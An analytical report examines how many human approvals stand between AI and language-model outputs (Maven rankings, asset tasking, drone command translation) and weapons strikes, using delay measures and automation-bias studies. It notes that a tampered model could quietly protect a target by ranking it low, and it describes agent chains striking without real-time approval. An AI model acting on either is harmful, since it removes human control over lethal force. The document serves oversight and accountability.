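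Ranking affects which targets are struck even if people carefully approve every strike. Suppose the board holds 300 nominations and the staff have time to examine only the top 100. Every target they approve is lawful and correctly identified. A launcher ranked 240th goes unexamined and fires that night, though nobody decided to spare it. A model that somebody had tampered with could protect a launcher by ranking it low, and approvers would see nothing to reject. Cooper's assurance that people decide "what not to shoot" does not apply to entries that nobody has opened.

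A tired officer may also read "priority 1" as a sign that the identification is certain, but a ranking by strategic importance reflects how much a target would matter if the identification is correct. A doubtful report of a senior commander's location could rank above clear video of a truck, and the report would need closer checking.

Staff left material unexamined long before they had language models. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. He favors using AI in target selection for this reason. A model's ranking could well be better than the order in which reports arrive. But faster software can lengthen the list. If a staff can examine 500 targets a day, lengthening the list from 1,000 to 5,000 cuts the share it can examine that day from half to a tenth.

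Probasco reports that Army leaders want units using Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. An officer who dismisses a target has looked at it and can explain why. The log should therefore separate "rejected" from "never opened", and an investigator should record the target's rank on the list, the length of the list and the number of entries that people opened.

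An officer could also open ten randomly chosen entries each day from the part of the list that nobody reached. If 5% of those entries deserved a much higher rank, one day's sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Over five days, with a new list each day, the chance would be above 90%.

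## Assigning weapons and units to targets

After staff have approved the launcher as a target, someone still has to choose a weapon and order a unit to fire. A language model that helps with this step, called asset tasking, can write the order, and other software can carry it out without anyone rewriting it.

An order to the guns is a form with fixed fields, such as the grid reference, the type of shell, the number of rounds and the unit that will fire them. The receiving software can check that each field has the right format, but not that the target is at the grid reference. An eight-digit grid reference has four digits for the position to the east and four for the position to the north. In each group, the first digit counts tens of kilometers and the last counts tens of meters. If a model writes 4 instead of 3 as the first digit of either group, the aim point shifts by 10 kilometers and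 the order still passes the format check.

By this stage, most of the people who approve a typical strike have already done so. A commander may have studied the film of the launcher and approved the attack at 16:05. If the model writes the order at 16:06, that approval doesn't count, because the commander never saw the grid reference in the order.

### How software ranks the candidates

Maven's ranking tool weighs time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls it the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and says it also considers the most suitable munition, the weapons each aircraft is carrying and the position of friendly troops.

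Ranking candidates for a single target is simple. A program can discard any unit that lacks the right weapon or enough fuel, then sort the rest by how soon they can reach the target. Suppose fighter A can reach the launcher in six minutes, fighter B in nine, and fighter C in five, but C would run out of fuel on the way home. The program discards C and ranks A first.

Sorting no longer works once there are several targets. Suppose staff also want to strike a radar, which A can reach in eight minutes and B in thirty. Sending A to the launcher and B to the radar takes 36 minutes of total flight time, while swapping them takes 17. Mathematicians call this an assignment problem. The goal is to find the set of pairings with the lowest total, in this case of flight time, while giving each aircraft at most one target. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten aircraft with ten targets, but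 optimization programs can find the best one without trying them all. A language model could write a list of pairings that looks just as orderly without having compared the alternatives.

The best set of pairings can look wrong to an approver. An officer who opens the launcher's card sees aircraft B recommended, although aircraft A could get there three minutes sooner. The reason is on the radar's card. Switching the aircraft would delay the strike on the radar by 22 minutes.

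Public evidence suggests that a separate program does the ranking in Maven and that a language model may pass requests to it. CSIS describes a recommendation algorithm and places the language models in a different layer. In its launch text for that layer, Palantir promised to connect language models with other military models, including one for "effects pairing", or matching weapons to targets (quoted by Poulson in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). Language models may also make suggestions of their own. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps, though CSIS doesn't say whether these included a choice of weapon.

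Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favor a similar division of labor for air strikes. They liken aircraft allocation to the scheduling that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do every day with proven algorithms. They give language models only narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents for allies. They doubt that AI tools can reliably choose the munition for each target, and they leave that choice to experienced people.

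A language model that only passes on requests can still cause a wrongful strike. Suppose an officer types, "Hit the launcher within ten minutes, with a blast too small to reach the farmhouse." The model turns this into a query for the ranking program but leaves out the limit on the blast. The program works correctly, but it ranks the aircraft without that limit. An officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell that the limit is missing, but could if the screen also listed the limits in the query. The count of human decisions starts when the model writes the query, because the error occurs there.

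### Links from the order to the weapon

A link is fielded if a deployed unit has it, trialed if people have used it in a test or demonstration, and proposed if somebody has only suggested it.

The best-documented link is between Maven and the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the software the Army and Marine Corps use to direct artillery. Maven can read the status of firing units from AFATDS and send back target assignments and fire orders. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven sends them automatically "upon human approval".

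This link is fielded. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes a five-person team from the Kentucky National Guard that used Maven at an air base in Qatar. An intelligence analyst worked with the software's findings, and operations staff validated them against the commander's objective. Confirmed targets could then go to AFATDS to generate fire missions, and the team could send digital information to the brigade's fire control staff in Jordan. Sandboxx describes these as fire missions in real combat operations, but Lyddane wrote only that the system could generate them. Lyddane's account therefore shows that a deployed unit had the link, but not that the unit used it to strike anything.

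The link grew out of a test in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts that an AI program searched satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a HIMARS rocket launcher a command to fire, and a rocket destroyed the tank. If one officer had the authority to confirm, this path had one approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the corps's first Maven experiment, that August, did not go especially well, so the successful shot is weak evidence of the system's reliability.

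The U.S. Army is developing the AFATDS Artillery Execution Suite to replace AFATDS. In a May 2025 trial, the new software sent a fire mission to a HIMARS launcher, which completed the mission as a dry fire, without launching a rocket. An investigator who has counted the approvals on the AFATDS path will have to check the permissions again once the new software is in use.

A Palantir representative told Rozouvan, a reporter for Janes, about another link, which sends a message over Link 16, a military radio data link, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to release the missile. The representative gave the example while describing an automated strike "that works", but Rozouvan names no air force that has used it. It is therefore safest to label the link "trialed", based only on the company's word.

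The path from the software's message to the strike has two human approvals if an officer on the ground accepts the assignment and the pilot can see the target and refuse. If the pilot sees only coordinates, the officer is the only approver, and if the officer approved the target before the software wrote the message, the path has no human approvals.

Palantir treats the degree of automation as the customer's choice. Polly Scully, who leads the company's UK defense work, told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt, within the law, "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting". Rozouvan also learned that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically. Two forces with the same software may therefore have different numbers of human decisions between a model's output and a strike.

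The links to Tomahawk cruise missiles and to the air tasking order are proposals. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a system like Maven could trigger the creation of planning packages in the Tomahawk's control software. Somebody would still have to order the launch, because a planning package is not a launch order.

They suggest feeding a commander's priorities directly into the software that builds the air tasking order. This would put the model's output at the start of the 72-hour cycle, before all the usual approvals. They also suggest generating the order from the approved attack plan, about 18 hours before the strike day and after those approvals. The order has a rigid, machine-readable format, and they think existing programs can probably produce it, while generative AI might help with the special instructions that pilots read. They expect people to review the results, which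 adds an approval only if the review covers the targets as well as the format.

Faster planning could also create a new route for late targets. The target list normally closes 36 hours before execution because a late addition forces changes to the rest of the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to work out those changes so that staff can add targets later. An investigator should diagram this route separately and find out who approves an addition once the joint force commander has signed the list.

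Some links carry data into Maven and are not on the path to a weapon. *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven* (Badder, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Army aviation specialists in Iraq were developing a way to import mission data into Maven. Automating the import removes some retyping, but it doesn't send an order to an aircraft.

| Link | Status | What it carries | Possible approvers | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
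| Maven to AFATDS | Fielded | Target assignments and fire orders | Officer who sends the order, officer who approves the fire mission, observer if the guns wait for a command | 1 to 3 |
| Palantir software to an aircraft's fire-control computer | Trialed, on the company's word | A target message | Officer who accepts the assignment, pilot | 0 to 2 |
| Decision-support system to Tomahawk planning | Proposed | A request for a planning package | Officer who accepts the plan, officer who orders the launch | 1 or 2, if the officer who orders the launch sees the target |
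| Decision-support system to air planning, at the start of the cycle | Proposed | The commander's priorities | Everyone who approves a planned air strike | 1 to 7 |
| Attack plan to air tasking order | Proposed | The order itself | Reviewer, mission commander, aircrew | 0 to 3 |

Each link adds at least one automatic handoff, and possibly more before the weapon receives its data. The aircraft path has at least two because the fire-control computer has to pass the target to the missile.

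### From three approvals to none

The invented artillery unit now keeps its target folders and strike orders in one system with a built-in language model. The targeting officer has already validated the launcher as a target. The model writes an order assigning the second battery and six rounds, and the orders system passes it to the guns' software. The rows differ only in the unit's rules for what happens between those two steps. The delays are also invented.

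| Rule | Approvers after the model's order | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| The guns load and wait for the observer's command | Fire support officer, commander, observer | 3 / 1 (1) / 15 min |
| The guns fire when ready | Fire support officer, commander | 2 / 1 (1) / 9 min |
| Accepting the assignment also sends the order to fire | Fire support officer | 1 / 1 (1) / 4 min |
| The software sends orders that meet a standing authorization | None | 0 / 1 (1) / 3 min |

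Each change can look like a minor improvement. First, the observer's approval becomes a veto. Then the unit lets the commander approve the target before the model writes the order, and a single click by the fire support officer completes the process. The commander is as busy as before and may feel just as much in charge, but only the fire support officer can now catch an error in the order.

The screen prompts that officer to judge whether the second battery is a good choice, so the officer thinks about range and ammunition and could easily overlook a wrong digit in the grid reference. A simple program could compare the order with the validated target and block the order if the positions were more than 50 meters apart. This would catch the 10-kilometer error every time without adding an approval, but it would not help if the validated position was also wrong.

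The number of targets gives forces a strong reason to remove decisions. According to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Stanley said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day. If each target needed three approvals after the order, officers would make more than 1,000 such decisions a day, compared with about 340 if each needed only one. Harper also reports that Maven now has over 100,000 users, twice as many as in January. Most of them probably cannot order a strike, but the total doesn't show how many can.

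### Weapons that fire without an approval

The last row of the table is hypothetical. There appears to be no public report of a US unit letting a language model send fire orders under a standing authorization. But for decades armed forces have used weapons that can fire without an approval. ARI notes that, under defined conditions, the Phalanx shipboard gun, the Navy's Aegis, the Army's Patriot and munitions like the Harpy can all select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. The first three defend against aircraft or missiles.

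Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. Semi-automatic mode requires an operator's approval before Patriot fires. Automatic mode gives the operator only a veto, so Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight, which is another veto. If the count starts when the system classifies an object as a threat, semi-automatic mode has one approval and automatic mode has none.

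Crews can easily confuse preparing a weapon with firing it, as happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each threat, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the units under the director's command were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched with its own seeker for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18, and destroyed it.

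The director's order was an approval by the four tests. It came after the false track appeared, the director knew about the track and could have withheld the order, and without the order no launcher would have fired. So the count is one, although the director did not intend to fire. An investigator should ask each approver whether they knew their decision would release a weapon. Asset tasking raises the same problem whenever a button marked "accept assignment" also sends the order to fire.

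After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific authorization. This added a human approval, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain it. Requiring approval can therefore leave the units unable to defend against such missiles. They launched nothing more in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

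ARI gives a good reason to doubt that these defenses set a precedent for letting a language model's orders go straight to a weapon. Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why one of them fired, whereas even the designers of a model that has learned from data may not understand how it works. Even fixed rules proved unreliable in a crowded sky. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and a village with a launcher in it is far more ambiguous than the sky.

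Some weapons select a target only after launch. A Harpy circles over an area and dives on a radar that is transmitting. The officer who launches it knows the area and the kind of target but not which radar it will hit, so the launch resembles a standing authorization. If a language model wrote the order to send the munition there, no human would approve the specific target unless someone had to confirm the radar before the dive. That confirmation needs a working radio link. ARI considers jammed communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also notes that nobody can call the weapon back when communications are jammed.

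US companies are connecting newer drones to Maven. DefenseScoop reports that Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack drone demonstrated autonomous target detection through Maven during an Army exercise. The number of approvals depends on what has to happen between detecting a target and attacking it.

### Spoken and written orders to drones

Language models come closest to controlling weapons in projects that turn a commander's words into instructions for drones. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which is behind Thunderforge, launched a $100 million prize contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The contest asked for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" (DIU, 2026). According to the news site NextGenDefense, the software must coordinate a fleet of air, ground and sea drones in real time.

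*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites two people familiar with the plan who said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions in the contest. They said it would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have any authority over targeting.

A model that only translates orders can still change which target a drone attacks. Suppose a commander says, "Strike the truck east of the barn," and the model writes an instruction for the truck to the west. Under the counting rules, the order is not an approval of the instruction, because the commander gave it before the model wrote anything. If the drones act on the instruction at once, the path has no approvals, even though a human ordered a strike. The description could differ under Directive 3000.09, because the commander selected a specific target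 and the drones might qualify as semi-autonomous.

A demonstration by Scout AI, a California company, came close to this case. The order was to destroy a blue truck 500 meters east of an airfield and send confirmation. According to the news site TechSpot, an off-road vehicle drove to its waypoint, released its drones and directed them to the truck, an unarmed test target. One drone received "computational clearance" to set off its explosive charge on impact. Each machine had its own AI agent, which issued further commands to the driving or flight controls. The strike went ahead "without real-time human intervention".

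If that description is accurate, there were no human approvals and at least three automatic handoffs. The agent that interpreted the order passed it to the vehicle, the vehicle passed it to the drone, and the drone's agent passed it to the flight controls. Scout AI (2026) said in a press release that its system, Fury, had run a ground vehicle and several drones on real hardware without scripts or manual operation. Chief executive Colby Adcock nevertheless says that Fury "keeps the human at the center", in a statement carried by New Atlas. A human did give the order. According to NextGenDefense, commanders can also review Fury's mission reports, but these are written after the strike.

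The demonstration shows that a chain of agents can take a written order all the way to an explosion. It doesn't show whether the Pentagon would permit this in combat, or how often the agents would choose the wrong truck on a road with twenty trucks. Other work with agents stops well before the use of a weapon. For example, a prototype from MIT Lincoln Laboratory generates flight paths using a manager agent, a researcher agent and a mission planner agent.

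A read-back would restore an approval with little extra effort. Before the drones moved, the software could show the commander the instruction as the model had written it, with the chosen truck marked on a current image, and wait for approval. A later confirmation, with a drone's camera already on the truck, would catch more errors, such as when the chosen truck had driven away and another had taken its place. If the drones were out of radio contact by then, the commander would have only the first image to judge from.

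## Measuring the delay and the time each approver has

The delay in the triple doesn't show how long anyone looked at the target. A two-hour delay could include forty minutes of careful reading, or two ten-second glances and a long wait. With the right records, an investigator can divide the delay into machine time, waiting, human review and weapon flight.

### The four parts of the delay

Machine time is the time software spends processing the output or moving it between systems. Human review is the time approvers spend examining the target before they decide. Weapon flight is the time from the munition's release until it strikes. Waiting is all the remaining time, including time in a queue, work by people who can't stop the strike, and an aircraft's journey to the target.

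In the first worked example, the invented artillery unit's shell landed 2 hours and 3 minutes after the model finished its summary. Suppose the unit's records also show when each approver opened the entry for the launcher.

| Part | Time in the example | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 1 minute | Logs of when each system received and sent the entry |
| Waiting | 102 minutes, including the crew's preparations | Gaps between the other records |
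| Human review | 19 minutes: analyst 4, targeting officer 12, commander 3 | Logs of when each approver opened the entry and decided |
| Weapon flight | 1 minute | The crew's firing report and drone film of the impact |

The approvers used 19 of the 123 minutes. If two of them had examined the target at the same time, those minutes would count once in the delay, but the investigator would still record each person's review time.

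These logs can overstate or understate the time an approver spent reviewing a target. The targeting officer may have had the folder open for twelve minutes but been on the telephone for ten of them. If a commander reviews the target in a briefing and never opens the entry, the log doesn't record that review.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe documents that would date the larger stages of planned air strikes. The target list, the attack plan and the air tasking order each have a deadline. The order also gives each aircraft's planned time over its target, and crews file mission reports. None of these documents would show how long a commander studied the target list.

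Some forces may not have the records needed to measure the delay. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If nobody knows when a model produced its output, an investigator can't measure the delay, but could still measure review time from the approvers' logs.

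### Whether anyone can use the time

A long delay prevents a wrongful strike only if new information reaches someone who can still stop it. In the depot example, the bomb fell 32 hours after the air commander, the last approver, had approved the attack plan. Suppose a drone films children behind the depot during those hours. The delay helps only if it is someone's job to notice them, connect the film with the planned strike and reach an officer who can cancel it.

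Staff working from an old copy of the target list may miss a correction. A missile that flies for an hour adds an hour to the delay, but nobody can use that hour to stop the strike unless the missile can be redirected or destroyed in flight. An investigator should record the last moment someone could have stopped the strike, and who would have received new information before then.

Defense One blamed haste for the failure to check targets in Iran, concluding that the military was finding targets faster than it could verify them. Central Command had apparently not validated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against data from the agency that handles satellite imagery. Haste is a plausible explanation, but a slow process can also leave an old record unchecked for years if nobody has to review it. The date when staff last checked the record, and the number of other targets they were handling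 at the time, would help to separate the two explanations.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the figure to The Washington Post. On average, the military struck a target about every 86 seconds.

That is the interval between strikes across the whole force, and it would equal the review time only if one person approved every target, one after another, on the day of the strikes. An investigator could estimate the average review time by dividing the approvers' total working time by the number of approvals. Suppose each of the 1,000 targets needed three approvals, and each approver worked a twelve-hour shift. Ten approvers would have had an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each approval, while a hundred would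 have had 24 minutes. The US military has not published the number of approvers.

The approvers may also have done much of their work before the war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that staff identify and plan many targets long in advance. The United States chose when to begin, so its first day of strikes probably relied heavily on such targets. But even months of preparation do not guarantee a long review. A commander who spent an hour a day reviewing 1,000 targets over the 30 days before the war would have had 108 seconds for each.

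Commanders can also approve a whole list at once, so a planned air cycle that takes three days may still leave them only seconds to review each target. They probably spend most of their review time on a few difficult cases and hardly look at the rest.

The pace fell after the first day. Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which Breaking Defense also reported, is about one every four minutes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total at the one-month mark, which would be one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. By Stanley's figures, the force averaged about 324 targets a day after the first day, roughly a third of the opening rate. The rate may have fallen because the first day's targets were prepared in advance, but the force may also have had fewer aircraft available later or fewer targets left to strike.

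### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco reported that the Army's goal is 1,000 targeting decisions an hour and that the XVIII Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with roughly 20 people. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time between them in an hour, so a cell of that size would have an average of 72 person-seconds for each decision if it met the goal. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* expresses the goal as one decision every 3.6 seconds. This is the rate for the whole cell, so each person could have longer than that to think.

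The 72 seconds would have to cover all the cell's work on a target. If only five of the 20 people could approve targets, they would have 18 seconds for each decision, or nine if two of them had to approve every target. But the goal includes decisions to dismiss targets, some of which are quick. If the cell dismissed 800 targets at 20 person-seconds each, it would have 280 person-seconds for each of the other 200.

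Vision of Humanity says Admiral Cooper "seemingly confirmed" that the military had reached the goal. In a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, Cooper said AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but he gave no number of decisions per hour. A tool that searches a day's reports in four seconds reduces machine time, but the officer who reads the results may take as long as before.

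### The claimed gains in speed

The most widely repeated measure of Maven's effect is that about 20 people can do targeting work that once took more than 2,000. Probasco compared the corps's cell with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and reported that the corps had matched the earlier cell's performance. The researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, watched a development exercise in June 2023, and used Maven data that the corps shared. This is good evidence that the corps needed far fewer people in exercises, but it doesn't show how the cell would perform in combat. The study also doesn't say how it measured performance, and the corps was a partner in the research.

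If the two cells handled the same number of targets in the same time, each person in the smaller cell handled a hundred times as many targets. The smaller cell would lose little if most of the 2,000 people in the larger one had been collecting and copying data, but it would lose many chances to catch an error if several hundred of them had been checking each other's work.

The anonymous official's claims of a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models have weaker support. CSIS, which places the official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, repeats the figures without explaining which tasks the official timed or whether the error rate changed. CSIS also says the 1,000 targets struck on the first day were ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier figure.

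The two gains would multiply to fifty only if they applied to the same work. Suppose a target takes ten hours, five for handling data and five for review and waiting. If software handles the data fifty times faster, that part takes six minutes and the whole target still takes five hours and six minutes. To make the whole process fifty times faster, the force would have to cut review and waiting as well.

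In a more specific estimate for the air tasking cycle, published in July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could speed up steps that take up 60 of the cycle's 72 hours. They expect allocating aircraft to take only a few hours, down from 12 to 18, because software would produce a schedule in minutes and people would then review and adjust it. Producing the air tasking order would take only as long as people needed to review and approve it.

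The 60 hours appear to be the combined length of three stages: 24 hours for developing and nominating targets, 30 for choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, and 6 for producing the order. The first two overlap by 12 hours, so the three stages take 48 hours from start to finish. Even if they took no time, 12 hours of guidance and 12 hours of unit planning would remain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not predict a new total. Their estimate is based on doctrine, delivery companies' scheduling software, the corps's experience with Maven, and a 2005 dissertation that they checked against a newer Air Force manual. Nobody has yet built and tested the complete system they propose.

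### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known account of very short reviews concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, quote an intelligence officer who spent "20 seconds for each target" and approved dozens a day. The officer claimed to have added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Another officer said 36,000 more targets were waiting.

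The account first appeared in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Israel's military replied that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officer's account and the military's reply could both be true, since officers under pressure can reduce a required examination to 20 seconds. The officer's testimony covers one person's work, so it does not establish an average for the whole force.

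The reports did not describe Lavender as a language model, so the 20 seconds can't be used to estimate how long people spend on a language model's output. The case is still useful because the problem was in the review. If the officer could stop each strike and saw information about the target, the decision would pass the four tests and count as one approval, whether it took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

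The officer's own workload doesn't fully explain the haste. Reviewing 60 targets takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, and would take only five hours at five minutes each. The queue may explain more, because twenty officers working ten hours a day could clear 36,000 targets in one day at 20 seconds each but would need 30 days at ten minutes each. The officer may also have seen no reason to spend longer on a review that seemed to add nothing.

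### The pressure to shorten review

Hill and Gerras argue that human review becomes a military disadvantage as other parts of the kill chain speed up. More sensors produce more targets, and large numbers of uncrewed weapons have to act together. While an officer considers one decision, others pile up, the information behind them gets older, and people look for ways to clear the backlog.

They expect some approvers to bundle many recommendations into one decision, which leaves the number of approvals for each target unchanged as long as the approver still sees information about that target. Others would accept recommendations with little scrutiny, which also leaves the count unchanged but cuts the review time. Others might change the software's settings without permission so that it shows less information or makes more decisions itself, which could remove an approval even though the written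 orders stayed the same.

Some people with military experience see the same pressure. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must observe, interpret, decide and act. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts two examples from Manson's book. One officer described agreeing with an algorithm's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who used Maven to help Ukraine while commanding the XVIII Airborne Corps, said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". After the officer accepted a detection, other people might still have reviewed the target before a strike, but Donahue's remark suggests that he expects those later reviews to disappear too.

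Stanley replies that machines should process the data quickly while people supply context and legal judgment. Time saved on data could then go to judgment. Drew Cukor estimated that people once spent 97% of their time collecting data. Suppose a staff spent 97 hours collecting data on a batch of targets and 3 hours analyzing it, and software cuts the collection to 9.7 hours. The same staff could handle nearly eight times as many batches and still spend 3 hours analyzing each. If the commander demanded ten times as many, only 18 minutes would remain to analyze each one.

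Whether the saved time goes to judgment therefore depends on how many targets commanders demand. The evidence from the Iran war is discouraging. Manson told GZERO Media that the process had become so fast that it was eroding the ability to cross-check. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favor wider use of AI but warn that leaders may underestimate the time and people needed for difficult judgments.

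Hill and Gerras's argument is strongest for targets that will soon move or fire. Ten more minutes of review could let a rocket launcher escape, but would rarely matter for a depot that has stood in the same place for years. A force could therefore set a longer minimum review for fixed targets and keep the short minimum for urgent cases.

Research on how quickly people can understand a situation offers some guidance on the shortest useful review. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites such research to support ARI's proposed five-second minimum. In studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, those with less than about three seconds could not form even a basic understanding of the situation, and understanding kept improving with more time, up to about seven seconds. In separate research, people were significantly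 worse at telling friendly from enemy forces when position updates arrived about ten seconds late.

The driving studies support a minimum time for noticing what is on a screen. Judging whether a building is a depot takes longer, because the approver has to read the evidence and may need to compare reports. The ten-second finding concerns old position data, so it doesn't show that a longer review of a fixed building would do harm. The proposal also sets a minimum time between the recommendation and the attack, not a minimum review time, so an officer could spend the first four seconds on another target and press the button in the fifth.

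## When an approval would not stop an error

An approver who studies a target for ten minutes can still miss an error if nothing on the screen reveals it. If the other approvers read the same record, they will probably miss it too, and three approvals then protect no better than one.

### The chance that an error passes

Three independent approvers who each catch half of all errors let one error in eight through. That figure assumes that every error is visible to every approver. But suppose a record describes a building as a depot, and the only evidence of the families inside is in a file that no approver can open. That error passes however many people sign. Allowing for such errors, the chance that an error gets past everyone is

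c + (1 − c) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Here c is the share of errors that no approver can see, n is the number of approvers, and each d is one approver's chance of catching a visible error. The first term covers the hidden errors, all of which pass. The second multiplies the share of visible errors by each approver's chance of missing them. The numbers in the table are invented, and each approver in it catches half of the visible errors.

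| Approvers | Errors that pass if c is zero | Errors that pass if c is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40.1% |

In the right-hand column, adding a fourth approver lowers the pass rate by less than four percentage points, and no number of approvers can bring it below 40%. Giving the original three approvers a source that exposes a quarter of the hidden errors would lower c to 30% and the pass rate to 38.75%.

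Some errors are visible to only one approver. Five people or boards approved the strike on the rocket depot, but only the analyst had access to the informant's report about the families. If the analyst had a 50% chance of finding that report and the other four had no chance, the error would pass half the time, just as it would if the analyst were the only approver.

The formula also treats all visible errors as equally hard to catch. Suppose half of them are obvious and half are subtle, and each approver catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each approver still catches half of the visible errors on average, but three approvers now let through 36.5% of them instead of 12.5%, because most subtle errors get past all three. A larger share of errors may be subtle when a language model writes fluent text in the correct format.

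Approvers can also make each other less careful. An officer who knows that a board has already validated the target may check it less closely. If the first approver catches 50% of visible errors, the second catches 25% of those left, and the third catches 10% of those still left, about a third of the visible errors pass all three.

### Experiments on automation bias

Each approver's chance of catching an error depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can lead an approver to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it.

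*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews in simulated flight tasks, using an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), a follow-up with professional pilots, found that the bias persisted in crews. Neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation made a difference. Two people watching the same automation therefore shouldn't count as two independent checks in the formula.

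Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The study is mainly of historical interest because the participants were members of the public and the models now in use are much newer, but it suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer trust the software more without making the officer better at judging it.

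*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that came closer to targeting. The 558 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its mark, identified it as enemy or civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgment 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

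Suppose approvers behaved in the same way. An approver who notices half of the visible errors, but gives way to the software 60% of the time, stops 20% of the visible errors. With c at 40%, three such approvers would let through 70.7% of all errors, compared with 70% for a single approver who never gave way. This calculation probably overstates the problem for targeting, because the participants were judging from memory, and deferring to advice is more reasonable then than with a photograph on the screen. The participants were also not soldiers.

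Professionals also follow a language model's mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the other half scored 84.9%. All 44 doctors had training in AI, could ignore the advice, and had 75 minutes for the six cases.

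None of these experiments tested serving officers on a real targeting system, so they can't supply a value of d for Maven. They do cast doubt on remedies that rely on vigilance, since the pilots in the 2001 study who had training and reminders did no better. That doubt extends to the sensible advice in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

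### The strike on the school in Minab

A US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a new fence separated it from the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school also got a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

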